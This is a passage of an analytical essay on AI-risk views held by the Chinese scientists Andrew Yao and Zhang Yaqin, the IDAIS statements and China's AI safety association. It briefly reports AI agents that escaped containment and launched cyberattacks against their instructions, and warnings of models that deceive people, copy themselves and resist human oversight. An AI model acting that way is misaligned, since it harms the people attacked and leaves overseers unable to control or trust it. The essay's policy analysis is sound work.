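Their main remedy was testing before release. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger tests and, if necessary, a delay. They also wanted a "legal compact" to secure this, rather than voluntary promises alone. Delays matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall those after release. This demand is narrower than the one from Ditchley Park, which would have required developers to satisfy regulators about every kind of red line.

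Loss of control appears only near the end, as one of the later dangers for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. The group used the word "existential" at Ditchley Park and in Beijing, but not in the Venice or London texts.

The signatories may have put the most urgent danger first. Misuse is also easier for rival powers to discuss, since neither Washington nor Beijing gains when a gang shuts down a hospital. In either case, the London signatures are weaker evidence than the earlier ones of whether Yao and Zhang fear runaway AI.

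The London text is mostly about malicious people who use AI as a tool, but at least one convener later returned to AI that causes harm with no malicious person behind it. On 23 September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks contrary to their instructions.

### Influence on governments

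The Beijing participants met senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day and presented the red lines. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is weak evidence of influence, because the account comes from the organiser and doesn't name the officials, and because expressing enthusiasm doesn't commit them to anything.

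The participants met officials again in Shanghai in 2025. That week Yao also joined Hinton at a meeting with Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Concordia AI notes that the official summary does not specify which risks they discussed.

The better evidence concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It debuted in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. In their account, a small group of well-connected Chinese experts got the idea of building their own institute from the British and American ones of late 2023. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, until the founders settled on a network of existing institutions.

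Singer and colleagues profile four people as builders of the association: Yao, Xue, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Yao's Shanghai institute co-hosted the launch. Zhang is not among the four, although ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that in July 2024 he and Yao both publicly urged China to set up an AI safety institute.

The document the association handed out there borrows from IDAIS almost word for word. The Venice signatories wrote that promising steps by the international community show that cooperation "is achievable despite geopolitical tensions". In the Paris document, existing steps by the international community show a willingness to cooperate "despite geopolitical tensions". The Chinese versions are even closer. The Paris document also includes IDAIS's red lines, early-warning thresholds and mention of existential risk.

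The association left out nearly everything that would constrain a Chinese company, including compulsory registration, safety cases and a fixed share of spending. Several of the same people worked on both texts, so the borrowing shows that they could get IDAIS language into a document from a body with government support, but not that they changed the government's mind.

Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backed the association mainly to secure a place in international discussions. When they wrote, it had no visible staff or budget of its own and did not test models. However, an official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed in July 2025 that it had government support. Safety comes before development in the association's English name but after it in the Chinese name.

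Singer and colleagues suggest that concern about catastrophic AI in China was partly imported. They trace this concern among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s, well before IDAIS, but credit foreign summits and statements with making it a respectable policy subject. The institute also follows a foreign model.

Yao and Zhang are also senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs and the British government publishes, though a separate team writes it. Zhang co-authored the 2025 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a meeting that Singapore's government organised. A second meeting in May 2026 produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

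### Statements that bind no one

An obvious objection to IDAIS is that its statements, which mostly tell governments and companies what to do, bind no one. Companies have a poor record of keeping even the promises they make about their own conduct. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks with limits on acceptable risk. None of the Chinese companies that signed has done so, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and compliance elsewhere is patchy. The London signatories evidently saw this problem, because they asked for a legal compact.

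Gardels, who co-founded one of the hosts and is hardly neutral, replies by comparing IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. The conferences could not bind anyone either, but he credits them with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On this view, a statement is useful if it gives officials something to negotiate from when they are ready. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that the United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026. The London signatories had asked the two countries to coordinate, but nothing links the talks to IDAIS.

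The comparison is fair but limited. Pugwash had been meeting for six years before the test ban, and IDAIS is only three years old. But Gardels puts his hope in "disinterested scientists", and the Beijing signatories included the head of the AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research. Nuclear tests were also easier to police. Instruments in other countries can detect a large explosion, whereas a company can train a dangerous model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Until somebody develops the verification methods that the Venice signatories called for, a treaty on AI would depend much more on trust than the test ban did.

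## What they say in their own speeches

Yao's and Zhang's own speeches, interviews and articles are better evidence of which arguments persuade them than the joint statements they signed. Both began warning about AI risk before the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023.

### Before October 2023

Zhang was discussing AI ethics by January 2021, in an online World Economic Forum session. According to AIR's transcript, he told the panel that engineers should put ethics and values above technology, and recalled chairing Baidu's committee on data privacy and security. When the moderator asked about red lines, Zhang called for open dialogue and for better tools against biased data and privacy leaks. These are common concerns at companies that hold a lot of personal data, and none of them involves catastrophic risk.

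By 2023 his warnings were broader. On 19 May he told CGTN, China's state broadcaster, that nations should put safety and responsibility ahead of all technical and industrial advances (*AI safety and responsibility above all else*, 2023). Later that month he signed the Center for AI Safety's letter on the risk of extinction from AI. On 27 June he told the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin that AIR was putting large models onto phones and robots, and that connecting the information world to the physical and biological worlds would create many safety problems (Tsinghua AIR, *AI Era to Instill More Confidence in Entrepreneurs, Researchers, and Enterprises*, 2023).

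That remark grew out of work at Zhang's own laboratory, AIR, and he has expanded on it ever since. AIR was using AI to generate examples of rare accidents for training self-driving cars, because real accidents are too scarce to learn from. It had also built BiomedGPT, a model trained on proteins, genes and medical literature.

Yao's earliest clear warning seems to be from 10 June 2023, when he discussed AI safety with Stuart Russell at a conference in Beijing. He wanted countries to agree on how to govern AI before anyone built AGI and an arms race began. But he was mostly worried about people misusing AI. He suggested that when a machine seems to be manipulating people, its owner may be the one doing it, with the intention hidden in complicated software. Russell warned instead that humans could lose control of their future, as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans. Both men's remarks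 come from a machine translation, Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), so the exact wording is uncertain.

These dates show that neither IDAIS nor the *Science* paper started either man's concern. They don't rule out Western influence, since Yao was talking to Russell and Zhang was speaking at a forum based in Switzerland.

### Yao on missing guarantees

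In July 2024 Yao spoke at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Sun (2024), in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, reports him saying that AI amplifies the risks that came with the internet. Citing Alan Turing, he added that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reports a starker remark he made that month, that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons.

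A year later, in June 2025, he was worried about AI systems themselves as well as their owners. He said that once large models become intelligent enough, "they will deceive people", and called for attention to existential risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the remark from the South China Morning Post. MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has an interest in finding Chinese allies.

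Yao made his most distinctive argument in July 2025. He argued that AGI is arriving sooner than expected, and that safety matters all the more because AGI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

The designer of a traditional algorithm, such as a program that sorts names alphabetically, can prove that it will sort any list correctly and can calculate the largest number of steps it will take. A large language model is instead produced by training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on many examples. Developers cannot prove how it will behave in a new situation, so they have to rely on tests, which cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

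Most engineers can accept a system that fails only rarely, but cryptographers are trained not to, because attackers look for the inputs that break it. A lock that opens for one wrong key in a million is useless against a burglar who can try a million keys. The problem is worse when a model deceives its testers. In Yao's field, the defense against an attacker is a proof that holds whatever the attacker tries. If AGI comes soon, it may come before anyone has such a proof.

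It is unclear whether anyone could produce one, because nobody has defined harm by an AI system as precisely as cryptographers define breaking a code.

Yao's argument shows that developers cannot rule out a disaster, but not that one is likely. The lack of a safety proof isn't evidence of danger. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. The argument is strongest where a single failure would be irreversible, since nobody could then learn from the mistake.

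The argument sounds like Yao's own, but Russell had made a similar complaint at the Beijing conference in 2023. Russell said that aircraft engineers can explain how a plane's structure keeps it in the air, but nobody can connect what happens inside a language model to the properties people want from it. Yao had been proving results about security for four decades by then, so he already understood what a guarantee is. In Jin's article, however, Yao attributes the idea that people may struggle to control AGI to "several experts" rather than arguing for it himself.

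Yao's remarks at the same conference in July 2026 were mostly about science and education. He appeared with Gilles Brassard, a founder of quantum cryptography, and predicted that AI in five years would be quite different from today's. China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) ran the story under a headline about an academician sounding the alarm, which referred to Yao's warning that even MIT and Tsinghua will fall behind unless their teachers and students adapt quickly. He expected major breakthroughs in education within three to five years, with people and AI working as one team.

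The magazine reports nothing from Yao about catastrophe. The subject was not taboo, because President Xi Jinping had called for measures to "forestall loss of control" at the same conference the day before, according to MIRI. But Yao had signed the London statement only three months earlier, and one conversation about research is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying.

### Zhang on machines and bodies

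Zhang spoke about AI risk on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum, which a research centre of China's cabinet organises in Beijing. Yicai Global reported him as saying that AI's dangers were still manageable but would increase rapidly as AI spread from information to physical and then biological systems.

A person can check a chatbot's false sentence before acting on it, but when a self-driving car is wrong, the mistake is already an action. A mistake inside a human body may be impossible to undo. The organisers' Chinese record also includes a warning about connecting models to finance, the military and the power grid, where one error could affect millions of people at once.

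Zhang went further in a 2024 Chinese text on the Tsinghua AIR website, where he lists survival risk (生存风险) as a separate danger and compares it to nuclear weapons and pandemics. He also rejects the idea, which he says is common among technologists, that they should finish the technology before governments regulate it. So Zhang has raised existential risk in Chinese under his own name, not only in translations of joint texts.

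Zhang's theory explains accidents better than it explains misuse or loss of control. A model that only produces text could help a terrorist make a virus if the terrorist did the physical work. The AI agents that Bengio described to the UN Security Council in 2026 had no bodies, but they still launched attacks. Zhang has since widened his list of risks. In late 2025, in his preface to an issue of the Chinese journal 科技导报, he wrote that the risk of AI helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks had risen from low to medium. He also warned of models that deceive people, escape their constraints and resist human oversight.

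Zhang sets out his remedies most fully in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), dated 6 June 2024. He wants regulators to grade models by risk and set limits and tests for the most advanced ones. He also wants companies to label AI-generated content as they label advertisements, and every robot to have a person or company legally responsible for it. He calls for red lines, more spending on risk research, and international cooperation through joint laboratories and common standards.

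He clearly shares some of these positions with others. His red lines against self-copying and power seeking follow the IDAIS statement from Beijing almost word for word. The AIR text also repeats the demands from Ditchley Park that governments register powerful models and shut down every copy of a model that crosses a red line.

The rule about robots looks more like Zhang's own idea, because he started Baidu's self-driving programme and the rule works like a number plate, which lets the police trace a car to its owner. It would give owners a reason to be careful and help victims after an ordinary accident. It would do little about an AI system that had copied itself onto stolen computers, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

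### Ten percent or a third

At the March 2024 forum, Zhang proposed that AI developers spend 10 percent of their funds on studying risk. Less than two weeks earlier, he had attended the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, which issued a statement calling for a third. The *Science* paper he co-authored, published that May, also called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets. In the June article, seventeen days later, Zhang put the figure at "10%+".

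The two demands are compatible because the plus sign makes a tenth the minimum, and a third is more than that. But they apply to different budgets. Zhang's June figure is a share of what companies, public funders and research institutes invest in large models. If a company spends 3 billion yuan on AI research and development, including 1 billion on large models, it would spend 1 billion on safety and ethical use under the *Science* paper's proposal and at least 100 million under Zhang's. The gap is smaller if "investment" includes chips and data centres that a research budget leaves out.

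Even 10 percent would be a large increase. Sun reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, estimated in July 2024 that only 1 percent of resources went to alignment or safety.

Zhang doesn't explain why he prefers the lower number. He may think companies would ignore a demand for a third, and he knows them well from AIR's joint projects. He used his own figure both before and after signing on to a higher one, which he would have had no reason to do if he were only repeating his colleagues' views.

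### A world full of robots

In March 2025 Zhang told the Chinese edition of Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, that robots may outnumber people within ten years because they will cost about as much as phones. He said that each person might have ten robots decades from now, some of them virtual, and that people might work only two or three days a week. He also said that China, a follower or bystander in the first three industrial revolutions, could lead the fourth.

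Zhang expects the world to have billions of robots, which by his own theory would make it more dangerous. He also expects 80 percent of each robot's "brain" to be identical, so one flaw in the shared part could affect most of the world's robots at the same time. His forecast is therefore a good argument for his safety proposals.

In that interview, Zhang also said that people should start taking AI risk as seriously as nuclear weapons now. But when the reporter asked for the greatest current risk, he named "AI isolation" (AI隔离), meaning countries splitting AI into separate systems for geopolitical reasons. He said people could overcome all the technical risks.

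His experience with self-driving cars may explain this confidence. In *Embracing the New Wave of AI*, a speech in Beijing that November, Zhang (2025) said that driverless cars had covered 200 million kilometres and were 17 times safer than human drivers. He called the risk from AI "real" and said it needed prompt action, but described himself as very optimistic overall. Engineers make cars safer by studying crashes and trying again, but this method doesn't work for existential risk, because society could not recover from a failure and try again.

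Open models are a more serious problem. Zhang predicts that about 80 percent of AI models will be open, and he praises Chinese developers such as DeepSeek for making the technology widely available. But he has also called for the ability to shut down every copy of a dangerous system at once, which nobody can do after thousands of strangers have downloaded it. Releasing only models that have passed strict tests would ease the conflict, but some of the most capable models would then have to stay closed.

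His hopes for Chinese leadership need not conflict with his warnings, since he says AI is not a zero-sum game and every country can win. But governments that believe they are in a race may be reluctant to slow down for safety, and talk of China leading a revolution probably strengthens that belief.

### Xi's letter to Yao

On 11 June 2024, three weeks after the *Science* paper appeared, Xi sent Yao a letter. The Economist described it as "praising his work on AI" and cited it as one sign that China's leader was listening to people who fear the technology.

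The Chinese text of Xi's letter to Yao doesn't mention AI. Xi praises Yao's 20 years of teaching and research since his return to China. He hopes that Yao will keep exploring ways to train innovative talent and will contribute to China's self-reliance in science and technology. Xi was replying to a letter from Yao about his work in education and research, according to the state news agency (Xinhua, 2024). Yao responded publicly in similar terms. In *President's reply seen as great honor for academic* (Zhao, 2024), he says he felt "greatly inspired" and would go on nurturing top talent.

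The letter is good evidence of Yao's standing, which he had evidently kept after signing a warning of human extinction. But it is not evidence that Xi shared the concern, or even that the two men had discussed it.

The Economist had better evidence from the Communist Party. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee first called for monitoring AI safety, and a study guide for officials rejected growth that sacrifices safety. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) also described safety as a rising priority for Beijing, though still linked to geopolitical competition. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical and warns Western readers against assuming that China's views are converging with theirs. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so an official who uses it may be thinking of political stability or leaked data.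 Xi's words in 2026 about keeping AI under human control are much less ambiguous, but nothing connects them to Yao.

### Disagreement in China

Many influential people in China want AI to advance faster. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build AGI, has compared AI's importance to that of Mao-era China's nuclear weapons and satellite project, according to The Economist. In August 2024, the magazine wrote that China's "doomers" were gaining influence. Eighteen months later, The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reported high levels of optimism among policymakers and the public.

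Dong Ting makes a deeper criticism in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), an article republished by the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, Yao and Zhang's own university. Dong argues that a threat to human survival hasn't united humanity because countries and professions compete to define the risk in ways that suit them. In Dong's view, talk of "existential risks" from frontier models makes American companies look indispensable, because they build those models. Dong likewise treats China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" as a challenge to Western dominance. Yao and Zhang have signed statements that use both phrases.

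Dong does not deny that AI is dangerous, and still wants technical research and safeguards. Dong proposes letting different systems of governance compete and learn from each other, instead of seeking one global agreement.

Countries' failure to cooperate on a risk is weak evidence that the risk is constructed. Dong accepts that climate change has a solid scientific basis, yet countries struggle to cooperate on that too, because each would like the others to bear the cost. Dong's point about professional interests is stronger. A theorist who says that AI lacks theoretical guarantees is also implying that theorists are needed, and an institute that studies AI risk could benefit from a rule that sends 10 percent of investment to such research. These interests are a reason to check the two men's arguments carefully, but they don't make the arguments false.

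The mathematician Shing-Tung Yau doubts that AI is as capable as such warnings assume. In CGTN's June 2026 interview *Shing-Tung Yau*, he said that AI could solve "nice, cute questions" but was far from making the breakthroughs that reshape mathematics. He had earlier argued, in The Standard's *AIs no wiz for Shaw Prize winner*, that AI would never replace people in creating new theories.

Even if either claim is true, most of the dangers that Yao and Zhang have warned about would remain. A system does not need a new theory to shut down a power grid or help someone make a known virus.
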